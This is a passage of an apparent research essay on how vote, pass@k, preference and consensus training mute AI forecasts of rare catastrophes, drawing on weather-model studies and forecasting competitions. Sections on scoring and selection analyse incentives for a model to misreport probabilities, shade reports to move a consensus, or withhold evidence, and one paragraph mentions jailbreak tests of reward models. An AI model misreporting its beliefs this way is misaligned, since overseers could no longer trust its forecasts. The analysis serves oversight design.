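Other fixes have similar limits. Shen and colleagues train a separate model on labelled problems to check the winning answer and, if it rejects that answer, the runner-up. This restored Qwen3-1.7B's coverage on AMC23 to 92.5%, but the method never checks answers ranked third or lower. Du and colleagues temporarily train the model away from its usual responses, sample again, and choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets of samples. Because a harmonic mean is less than twice the smaller share, a scenario with 5% in the first set scores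 below 10% however often it appears in the second.

Chen and colleagues go further by rewarding minority answers when the proof checker Lean does not confirm the majority's answer. If Lean confirms it, the samples that match it earn the reward. If not, those samples get a small penalty, and the remaining answers share a reward that favours the more popular among them. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 43.9 over nine benchmarks, the same as with training on true answers and better than the 41.4 with ordinary voting.

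In a comparison run, they rewarded the majority answer whether or not Lean confirmed it, and the score fell to 34.2. They attribute the drop to false consensus. But under their formula, this reward is identical to ordinary voting, which scored seven points higher. Either the two versions differed in some other way or the results of vote training vary widely between runs, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

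No proof checker can confirm a forecast, so this rule would always penalize the majority answer among a forecaster's samples. With eight samples, a lone dissenter would get a normalized reward of +2.6, compared with −2.6 under a vote. With only two scenarios, training would push the forecaster toward predicting each in half of its samples, whatever their true probabilities.

### Rewarding the best of k samples

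A developer can also reward a group of k samples if at least one is right. Researchers call the probability of this pass@k. In a group of eight, it is then worth using one sample to predict a rare scenario, because the other seven can cover recovery almost as well as all eight would.

Suppose that the outcome decides which samples were right, that a catastrophe has probability b, and that the model predicts it in a share p of its samples. The expected reward is

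b(1 − (1 − p)^k) + (1 − b)(1 − p^k),

which is highest when

p/(1 − p) = (b/(1 − b))^(1/(k − 1)).

For b = 2% and k = 8, the best share is 36%:

| Samples per group, k | Best share if the risk is 2% | Best share if the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% |
| 8 | 36% | 27% |
| 32 | 47% | 44% |

With one sample, the best policy never predicts the catastrophe. With two, it predicts the catastrophe exactly as often as it happens, because the expected reward is then 1 minus the expected Brier score of p. With larger groups, it predicts the catastrophe far too often for its samples to serve as a forecast.

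The match at k = 2 also depends on having only two outcomes. If three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, the best policy for k = 2 never samples the 2% outcome. The best policy for k = 8 samples it 12% of the time.

This reward gives a strong incentive to find a rare scenario but a weak one to estimate its probability. With two outcomes, a 2% risk and k = 8, never predicting the catastrophe lowers the expected reward by 0.019 from its maximum. Predicting it in 27% of samples, which would be the best share if the risk were 0.1%, lowers it by only 0.0008. An overseer who knew k could in principle calculate the model's belief from the share of samples that predict the catastrophe, but only if training had reached the best policy exactly.

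*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to train directly for this goal. Its method converts the rewards of a larger set of samples into an unbiased estimate of the direction that improves pass@k. This multiplies the ordinary learning signal by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the chance that one sample is correct. For k = 8, the multiplier is 6.9 when p is 2% and almost zero when p is 90%. In tests on Gemma 2, a small open model, higher values of k helped it solve harder problems, and lowering k during training improved single answers too. For a forecaster, ending training at k = 1 would bring back the reward that favours never mentioning the catastrophe.

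### What averaged ratings leave out

Chatbot developers usually train on human judgments instead of votes among samples. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If raters disagree, a single score per answer can't show who disagreed or how strongly.

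Suppose that one answer about the banking crisis mentions a 2% risk of collapse and another leaves it out. Suppose also that 95% of raters slightly prefer the reassuring answer, while the 5% who know the subject strongly prefer the warning. The reward model learns to score the reassuring answer higher by ln 19, or about 2.9. The gap would be the same if the specialists preferred the warning only slightly. If the chatbot initially includes the warning half the time, training with β = 1 lowers that to 5%, and training with β = 0.5 lowers it to 0.3%.

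Averaging numerical ratings partly reflects how strongly raters prefer one answer, but on a scale from 1 to 10, no rater can express a preference stronger than nine points. Suppose that 95% of raters give the warning 5 and the reassurance 6, while the specialists, who are the other 5%, give them 10 and 1. The warning averages 5.25 and the reassurance 5.75, so the warning still loses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when hidden differences between raters or situations affect the comparisons, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

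Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and a wide distribution indicates disagreement. An overseer can then rank answers by a low percentile instead of the average. In the ten-point example, the second percentile is 5 for the warning and 1 for the reassurance, so the warning ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Ranking by a low percentile made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The same rule would let any 5% of raters veto an answer, including raters who object to a justified warning.

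*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement among raters with a set of reward functions. For every pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the example, one function in twenty would score the warning higher, and a chatbot trained on that function would give the warning. If an overseer averaged the functions before training, the chatbot would again leave it out.

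None of these methods turns ratings into probabilities of events. If 5% of raters prefer the warning, that doesn't mean the risk is 5%. And if every rater overlooks the danger, the scores will vary little and the warning will still lose.

### Votes on forecasts

Nearly all of the vote experiments used mathematics problems with one right answer. The ideal model gives that answer every time, so voting does harm only when the majority is wrong. In forecasting, voting can do harm even when the majority is right. On questions about 2% risks, the vote for "no catastrophe" matches the outcome 98% of the time. The labels would look excellent if someone checked them, but training on them would still remove the catastrophe from the model's samples.

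How much this matters depends on what the overseer counts as an answer. If the overseer counts only a final "yes" or "no", the stated probability doesn't affect the vote. When every sample's final answer is "no", the group provides no training signal, so a stated probability of 2% can remain unchanged. Training on other questions might still shift it by changing the shared parameters, and the vote would not correct that shift.

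If the vote instead counts the stated probability as the answer, the most common figure wins. A model whose reports vary between 1% and 3% would settle on one figure, perhaps a round number. It could also learn to say "1%" for every unlikely disaster, much as a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem. If peers supply the votes and most of them say 0.1%, reports of 0.2% and 2% both receive no reward.

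The danger is greatest when the overseer uses the samples as the forecast, for instance by asking a model to simulate a hundred ways the crisis could unfold. Before vote training, a hundred samples would almost certainly include the 5% collapse scenario. One exact update reduces its probability to 0.7%, and a hundred samples would then omit it about half the time.

How the overseer groups scenarios can also decide the vote. Suppose a model predicts war in 20% of its samples and peace in 80%, but describes eight different routes to peace equally often. If each route counts as a separate answer, war wins with 20% against 10% for each route, and training pushes the model toward predicting war. If all eight count as peace, peace wins and training pushes the share of samples predicting war toward zero.

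## What weather models show about training on an average

Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of how a training target affects forecasts of extremes, because it produces outcomes to check against every day at hundreds of thousands of places. Many AI weather models learn to forecast an average over possible futures. The analogy with consensus training is only partial, because consensus training pulls a model toward other forecasters' predictions. But both kinds of training favour a middle value over an extreme one that might turn out to be right.

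### Why squared error mutes extremes

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature has a 90% chance of being 34 °C and a 10% chance of being 44 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C. If a model trains on squared error and must give a single number, its best forecast is the mean, 35 °C, which has an expected penalty of 9, compared with 10 for 34 °C and 90 for 44 °C. That temperature will not occur, and nobody reading the forecast could tell that a record was possible.

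Training on squared error loses information about the tail when a model has to summarize a whole range of temperatures in one number. On a yes-or-no question, squared error is the Brier score, so a model asked whether the record will be broken would still do best to answer 10%.

Training on squared error also blurs weather maps. If a model puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once where it forecast the storm and once where the storm hit, so a smooth map has a lower expected error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an AI model built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The version trained on squared error lost fine detail as it forecast further ahead. The version trained on a form of the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every threshold, kept realistic detail throughout. Lang and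 colleagues also note that groups of models trained on squared error tend to produce forecasts that differ too little from each other, so combining several such averages doesn't restore the missing range.

A model trained on the CRPS produces an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts that together represent a distribution. In the example, a large ensemble with a tenth of its members at 44 °C has an expected CRPS of 0.9, compared with 1.0 if every member is at 34 °C. The difference of 0.1 is the extra Brier loss from ignoring a 10% risk, 0.01, added up over ten degrees. For a 2% risk, the difference would be only 0.004, so the CRPS rewards a model only slightly for including rare extremes.

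### Records that AI models underestimated

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that give single forecasts, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately.

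Over all of 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately than HRES, and all three forecast wind more accurately. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The AI models underestimated both how many records would occur and how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that models based on physical laws don't have this "implicit ceiling". Zhang and colleagues add that AI models trained to forecast whole distributions probably face similar limits, because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 dispute these conclusions.

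### Judging only the record-breaking days

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an ideal forecast of the mean will underestimate outcomes selected for being extreme. Suppose the forecast is 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, temperatures follow a normal distribution, and the record is 40 °C. Days that break the record then average about 41.1 °C, which is 3.1 °C above the forecast. Days that break it by at least two degrees average 42.7 °C, or 4.7 °C above the forecast. The error grows with the margin even though the model's forecasts have no cap. This is the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

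Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other checks. To account for false alarms, they compared how often each model's record forecasts came true when the models caught the same share of actual records, and HRES did better. HRES also did better in cases where both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred.

The selection argument explains the AI models' growing error better than it explains HRES's smaller one. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of heat-record cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single physical simulation, which doesn't shrink toward the mean. But in the example above, a random draw from the correct distribution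 would also average 38 °C on record-breaking days, and its extra variability would increase its squared error. So HRES must have had some other advantage, such as extra information, a tendency to forecast too many extremes, or verification data that favoured it.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose authors include the lead author of the original study, measured how often each model forecast a record. The table compares HRES with Aurora, a newer AI model, in 2022:

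| Record | Model | Actual records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast too many heat records, which helps on any test limited to days when a record was broken. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting can't be its only advantage.

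HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues measured squared error on observed records only, but it did much worse than the AI models on longer-range forecasts when they used a weighted squared error that covers every case. This weighted score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it is a poor guide for an overseer who worries mainly about missed disasters.

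Biegert and colleagues measured how informative the forecasts were separately from how well calibrated they were, and found that all the models had similar information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method, after which the AI models usually forecast extremes better than the physics-based ones. Training on the mean had therefore muted the extremes in the forecasts without erasing the information about them, and an agreement reward can have the same effect. However, both studies fitted the correction to the same data they tested it on, so a forecaster who had to make the correction in advance would gain less.

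### Forecasting the whole distribution

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of heat records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In those cases, a probability read directly from the ensemble members would have been zero for temperatures that high.

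At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's (90% confidence interval 23% to 26%). Its probabilities were also close to the actual frequency of records, which occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, so that ensemble gave them too little probability.

Most of the gap in missed records arose because the physics-based ensemble was too narrow, which is easy to fix without AI. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction based on the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records above every member fell to between 9% and 16%. But the correction improved the Brier score for records by only 14%, and the corrected ensemble overestimated the probability of records. A wide enough ensemble can always avoid missing records,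 so the Brier score is better evidence of the AI systems' skill.

Twelve hours before London's temperature broke its record in the July 2022 heatwave, every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast a lower temperature than occurred, while the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to values near it. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

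Van Velthoven and colleagues asked what happens further beyond the record. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) and raised the threshold in steps, using the local standard deviation of past monthly extremes as the unit. The table shows how much the AI systems improved on the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the distribution beyond the threshold:

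| Forecast | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

The advantage was smaller for wind. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout, but U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than the ensemble at ten days and two standard deviations. GenCast-mini, a small model on a coarse grid, was worse at every threshold.

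The growing advantage for heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 heat observations were two standard deviations beyond the record, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. If that excess were spread evenly over the cases, always forecasting a probability of zero would also get a better Brier score than the ensemble, because zero scores better on average than any forecast above twice the true probability.

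The AI systems gave such heat a nonzero probability. WeatherNext 2's was about 68% of the actual frequency. But on the 28 extreme cases, its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Even at the old record, about 99% of its improvement for heat came from cases that broke no record.

The cold results are stronger evidence that an AI ensemble can forecast a real extreme. WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble, on the 203 observations of cold two standard deviations beyond the record.

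### Which version of the weather to trust

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers usually check forecasts against reconstructions that combine observations with a physical model. One such reconstruction, ERA5, covers past decades using one fixed model. Another, HRES-fc0, consists of the states from which HRES starts its forecasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

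Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to forecasts for 2020 and varied only the data used to measure the error. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on ERA5's records, two days ahead:

| Record | Model | Error measured against ERA5 | Error measured against HRES-fc0 |
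|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

For heat, GraphCast is better on one reconstruction and HRES on the other. Checking each model against its own reconstruction compares 1.42 with 0.87, which makes HRES appear much better. The ranking also reversed in cases where both models had forecast a heat record, so selecting cases by their forecasts doesn't settle which model is better. Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with versions of the AI models on the same data, and HRES again did better, but they used HRES-fc0, which comes from HRES's own system. The original finding is more robust for wind, where HRES has the smaller error on observed records whichever reconstruction is used.

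Wessel and colleagues' results also depend on this choice. Their main tests used HRES-fc0, on which both AI systems had been fine-tuned. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than either AI system for records at 72 hours. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble on ERA5 but did worse than every other model on HRES-fc0.

Weather stations are a more neutral test, though both reconstructions use their observations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. Between 50% and 52% of the station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI systems' advantage was much smaller than in the main comparison.

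These reversals are closely related to a problem with training on a consensus. The model learns the consensus's errors along with its information, and testing the model against the same consensus can't reveal those errors. Levy's test of how closely language models matched market prices likewise couldn't reveal errors the models shared with the prices.

### What differs besides the loss

Neither October study isolates how much of the improvement came from switching from squared error to scoring whole distributions, because the models also differ in design, training data and starting conditions. WeatherNext 2, for example, trained on data up to 2021, the year before the test, while GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018. GenCast-mini's poor wind forecasts also show that learning a distribution doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. The two ECMWF versions are much closer in design,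 but the comparison of their maps measured blurring, not how accurately they forecast records.

Weather models also have far more relevant data than anyone forecasting a catastrophe. They train on about four decades of global weather, so a temperature that breaks the record in one place may appear in the training data from another. Even so, observations quickly become scarce at greater extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 5,129 observations of record heat in 2022, but only four were 2.5 standard deviations beyond the record. A model forecasting an unprecedented disaster may have no similar events to learn from.

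### Scoring an ensemble without narrowing it

Even among versions of the CRPS, small differences can change how much a model gains by representing extremes. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M and an observation y, the ordinary CRPS is

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the members' average distance from the observation. The second reduces the penalty when members differ from one another, whereas a reward for agreement raises it. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025) explain in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* that spreading the members out usually increases the first term too, which limits the spread.

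The second term of the ordinary CRPS includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it understates the spread in a small ensemble. Suppose temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Two random draws from the correct distribution have an expected penalty of 0.85, while two members that both sit at the mean have an expected penalty of 0.80. Training on this score with two members would therefore reward a model for leaving out the tail.

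The fair CRPS corrects this by replacing 2M² with 2M(M − 1). The expected penalty is then 0.56 for the two random draws and still 0.80 for the two members at the mean. The correction matters because training with many members takes a lot of computation. Lang and colleagues trained their coarser model with four members and their finer one with two.

But the fair score has blind spots. With two members, it simplifies to

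½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

*DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ensemble member can receive no gradient in training even when its forecast is wrong. Suppose the temperature reaches 43 °C and the two members forecast 38 °C and 41 °C. The penalty is 2, the distance from the nearer member to the observation. It would still be 2 if the farther member had forecast 20 °C, so that member receives no gradient. If the members are on opposite sides of the observation, the penalty is zero however far apart they are. In larger ensembles, the highest member receives no gradient when it is above the observation, and the lowest receives none when it is below.

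Lang and colleagues describe a related case in which every ensemble member but one matches the observation, and the remaining one can take any value without changing the score. They warn that such cases become more likely when computers round numbers coarsely to speed up training, as they often do.

Over many outcomes, the fair score still rewards the right distribution. If F(x) is the true probability that the temperature is at most x, and G(x) is the model's probability, the average gradient on a member at x in a two-member ensemble is F(x) − G(x). This is zero everywhere only when the two distributions match. But the gradient is weak in the tail. If the true chance of exceeding 44 °C is 2% and the model gives it 0.1%, the average gradient on a member at 44 °C is −0.019, which pushes it toward higher temperatures. Only one member in a thousand is that high, so the model rarely receives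 this small push.

To remove the blind spots, Lang and colleagues introduced the almost-fair CRPS, a weighted average with 95% of the weight on the fair score and 5% on the ordinary one. When two members are both too hot or both too cold, the sizes of the gradients are:

| Score | Member nearer the observation | Member farther from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Almost-fair CRPS | 0.9875 | 0.0125 |
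| Fair CRPS | 1 | 0 |

The farther member now receives a small correction, but the training also slightly favors a narrower ensemble. Espinosa and colleagues used the same 95% weighting to train a two-member model of the ocean and sea ice, but scored each small patch of the map as a whole instead of scoring single points.

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares weather models of the same kind trained with the almost-fair CRPS and with two scores for whole spatial patterns. Overall accuracy was broadly similar, with somewhat larger differences in the tropics. Similar overall accuracy could still hide large differences in how the models forecast rare extremes, as with the five scores that Turtel and colleagues tested on a language model.

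## Training rules that keep rare outcomes worth modelling

An overseer can publish pooled forecasts and still train a model that studies rare outcomes, as long as the overseer never uses those forecasts to train or choose models.

### Scoring before pooling

Even if the overseer trains a model only on the score of its own reports, choosing between finished models can bring back the incentive to misreport.

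Suppose that three versions of a model report 0.1%, 2% and 5% for risks that are really 2%. With a consensus of 0.1% and equal weights, their expected Brier losses are:

| Version's report | Loss on its own report | Loss on the pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.00009 |
| 5% | 0.00090 | 0.00003 |

The version that forecasts 5% is the worst of the three when judged on its own reports but the best when judged on pooled forecasts, because the consensus cancels most of its error. An overseer who keeps whichever version improves the published forecast will therefore tend to select versions that exaggerate, even if none was trained on a pooled score.

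Training a new model on archived pooled forecasts would also pull it toward the consensus. An overseer can avoid both problems by archiving the raw reports and using only those to train and compare models. An overseer who trains on votes can't do this, because the vote is the score, and minority-preserving sampling protects only answers that are already popular.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a related rule, though their aim is to keep a predictor from learning to steer events. Under their rule, developers may compare saved versions of a model only on a fixed dataset, not by their errors after deployment. This would block selection on published forecasts, but a developer could still compute a pooled score on the fixed dataset, so the rule would also have to require scoring the raw reports.

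Bengio and colleagues propose a safer way to use the consensus. Their training data record other people's claims as claims, so the predictor must explain why "nine models forecast 0.1%" without presuming that 0.1% is right. A proper score on the predictor's own report then rewards it for giving the peers as much weight as they deserve. However, a model that can see the 0.1% can also copy it, at an expected loss of only 0.00036. The case for the design is still theoretical, and they give no algorithm for converting ordinary text into such records.

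### Rewarding what a model adds

An overseer who cares about the pooled forecast may want to reward a model for improving it. The obvious reward is the consensus's penalty minus the pooled forecast's penalty:

(c − y)² − (q − y)².

A model that copies the consensus earns zero. But the model's report doesn't affect the first term, so its best report is still 3.9%, the same as under ordinary pooled scoring.

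Comparing the consensus with the model's own report removes the exaggeration. The reward is then

(c − y)² − (r − y)²,

with expected value (b − c)² − (r − b)², so the best report is 2%. Copying still earns zero, and an honest, informed report earns 0.00036 on average.

This relative score makes luck matter much less when an overseer compares the records of models that answered different questions. Under the plain Brier score, a model that reports 2% gets a penalty 0.96 higher when the catastrophe happens than when it doesn't. Under the relative score, the difference is only 0.038. However, using the relative score has no effect in the training method described earlier, because all the forecasts in a group answer the same question. The consensus's score is therefore the same for each forecast and cancels out when the developer subtracts the group's average reward.

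Honesty stays optimal only if the model can't influence the consensus. If the model's own report makes up a share s of the consensus and the other forecasters average c₀, its best report is

(b + s × c₀)/(1 + s).

With s = 0.5 this is 1.37%. By reporting a probability below its own estimate, the model moves the consensus further from the truth and so scores better against it. Leaving the model's report out of the consensus it is compared with fixes this. But if peers see the report and all move to 2% before the overseer records the consensus, the model gets no reward for its warning and would score better by withholding the evidence. The overseer should therefore record the consensus before anyone sees the model's report.

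In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the human crowd. Many benchmark questions come from prediction platforms, so a model can match the crowd by finding and copying its forecast. If only improvement over the crowd counts, developers can show the model the crowd's forecast.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that substantially improved a weighted consensus of cyclone forecasts when its predictions were included. This shows that a model's contribution to a consensus can be measured, but it doesn't show that training a model on its contribution works, because WeatherNext Cyclones learned from past weather and cyclones.

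### Why a single prize distorts forecasts

Competitions also reward relative performance, but a prize for the top scorer undermines honesty even when the scoring rule is proper. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has probabilities of 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest described a similar strategy. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

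A single prize for the best forecast rewards models for reporting that a rare catastrophe won't happen. Suppose nine models report a 0.1% chance and a tenth estimates 2%. If the tenth reports its estimate, it wins only when the catastrophe happens, whereas by that same estimate it would win 98% of the time by reporting zero.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on its own score minus the average score of the others, so a forecaster raises its chance of winning by raising its expected proper score. The incentive is weak for rare events. In the running example, an honest warning raises the chance of winning from 10% to about 10.004%. When there are many questions, they run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever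 wins most often. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. This version requires the questions to be independent, so it doesn't suit questions about a shared crisis.

Choosing the best of many trained models is also a single-prize competition, and it favours models whose extreme forecasts happen to be right, even if no model plans for this. In a toy example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides whether each flip in a later series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. A forecaster that always says 2/3 has an expected log score of −0.64 per flip if the chance is 2/3 and −0.87 if it is 1/3. These scores are reversed for a forecaster that always says 1/3. The calibrated forecaster says 1/2 and gets −0.69 in both cases, so in a long series it will almost always finish second.

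Suppose a set of questions all depend on whether a financial crisis occurs, and the probability of one in any given period is 2%. In the 98% of cases without a crisis, a model that assumes there won't be one will usually top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing on several separate periods. This works well for events like elections, which can go either way each time, but ten periods would have only an 18% chance of including even one such crisis.

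### Extra weight on the tail

Rare events contribute little to an average Brier score, and none of these rules changes that. Paleka and colleagues consider a benchmark with 50 questions about events with even chances and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-chance events scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance ones gets a better score, about 0.099.

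The overseer can give questions about severe events more weight, as long as it chooses those questions before the outcomes are known. Under an agreement reward with λ = 0.5, modelling the tail keeps a quarter of its value, so multiplying the whole reward by four makes research worthwhile again but leaves the best report at 1.05%. Multiplying only the accuracy term by ten raises the best report to 1.83%, because it has the same effect on the report as cutting λ to 0.09. If λ = 1, no multiplier on the whole reward helps, because tail information has no value.

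*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tests two additions to an ordinary score, the threshold-weighted CRPS and a penalty for tail miscalibration. The researchers compute the penalty from the cases where the outcome exceeded a threshold. For each case, they find where the outcome fell within the part of its forecast above the threshold. If the forecasts are right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. They multiply the positions by the ratio of actual to forecast exceedances, then measure the average distance from an even spread. When they left out the ratio, the forecasts became much worse on every other measure, because the penalty no longer accounted for how often extremes happened.

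In a simulation, researchers blended two flawed forecasts of a random quantity. One was calibrated overall but wrong in the upper tail, and the other was right in the upper tail but too spread out below the middle. Training on the log score alone gave the first forecast 72% of the weight and produced a blend that was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As the tail penalty grew, the weight shifted entirely to the second forecast, which worsened the log score from 1.52 to 1.58.

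The researchers then trained three kinds of model on wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. The table shows changes from training on the CRPS alone, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
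| Simple statistical model | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The 187% figure looks worse than it is, because the simple model's overall calibration error was already small. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved more than its overall calibration worsened. The weighted CRPS had the better balance, improving tail calibration greatly with almost no loss of accuracy.

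The researchers also trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. An overseer who looked only at ordinary scores couldn't have told which versions were well calibrated in the tail. Both additions made the versions more alike in the tail.

A model can become better calibrated in the tail without learning more about extremes. The weighted CRPS improved accuracy above the threshold by only 0.1% to 0.4%, and the tail penalty worsened it by 0.7% to 2.0%. An example from Paleka and colleagues shows why calibration and knowledge can diverge. If 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual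 winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, with a lower total Brier penalty (0.85 compared with 0.99).

A calibration penalty therefore doesn't reward research. In the earlier example, where one question in twenty carries a 2% risk and the rest carry none, a model that always copies the 0.1% consensus is perfectly calibrated. To get the model to look for evidence, the overseer still needs a score that rewards distinguishing the risky questions from the others, such as the effort-rewarding scores described earlier.

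The penalty also needs extremes in the training data. The wind models had up to about 2,000, and the researchers still had too little data to study higher thresholds. If a training set contains no catastrophes, there are no positions to compare, and all the model can learn from the frequencies is to forecast fewer of them.

### Acting on the highest plausible risk

An overseer could act on the most worrying credible forecast instead of averaging forecasts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can hide a correct warning from a minority, whereas the highest estimate is always at least as high as the true risk because the correct member's estimate is among them.

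The method first removes implausible theories. It ranks theories by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of the theory itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk among the kept theories is never below the true risk. This holds even if the data aren't independent, but the true theory must be among the candidates from the start and the posterior probabilities must be exact.

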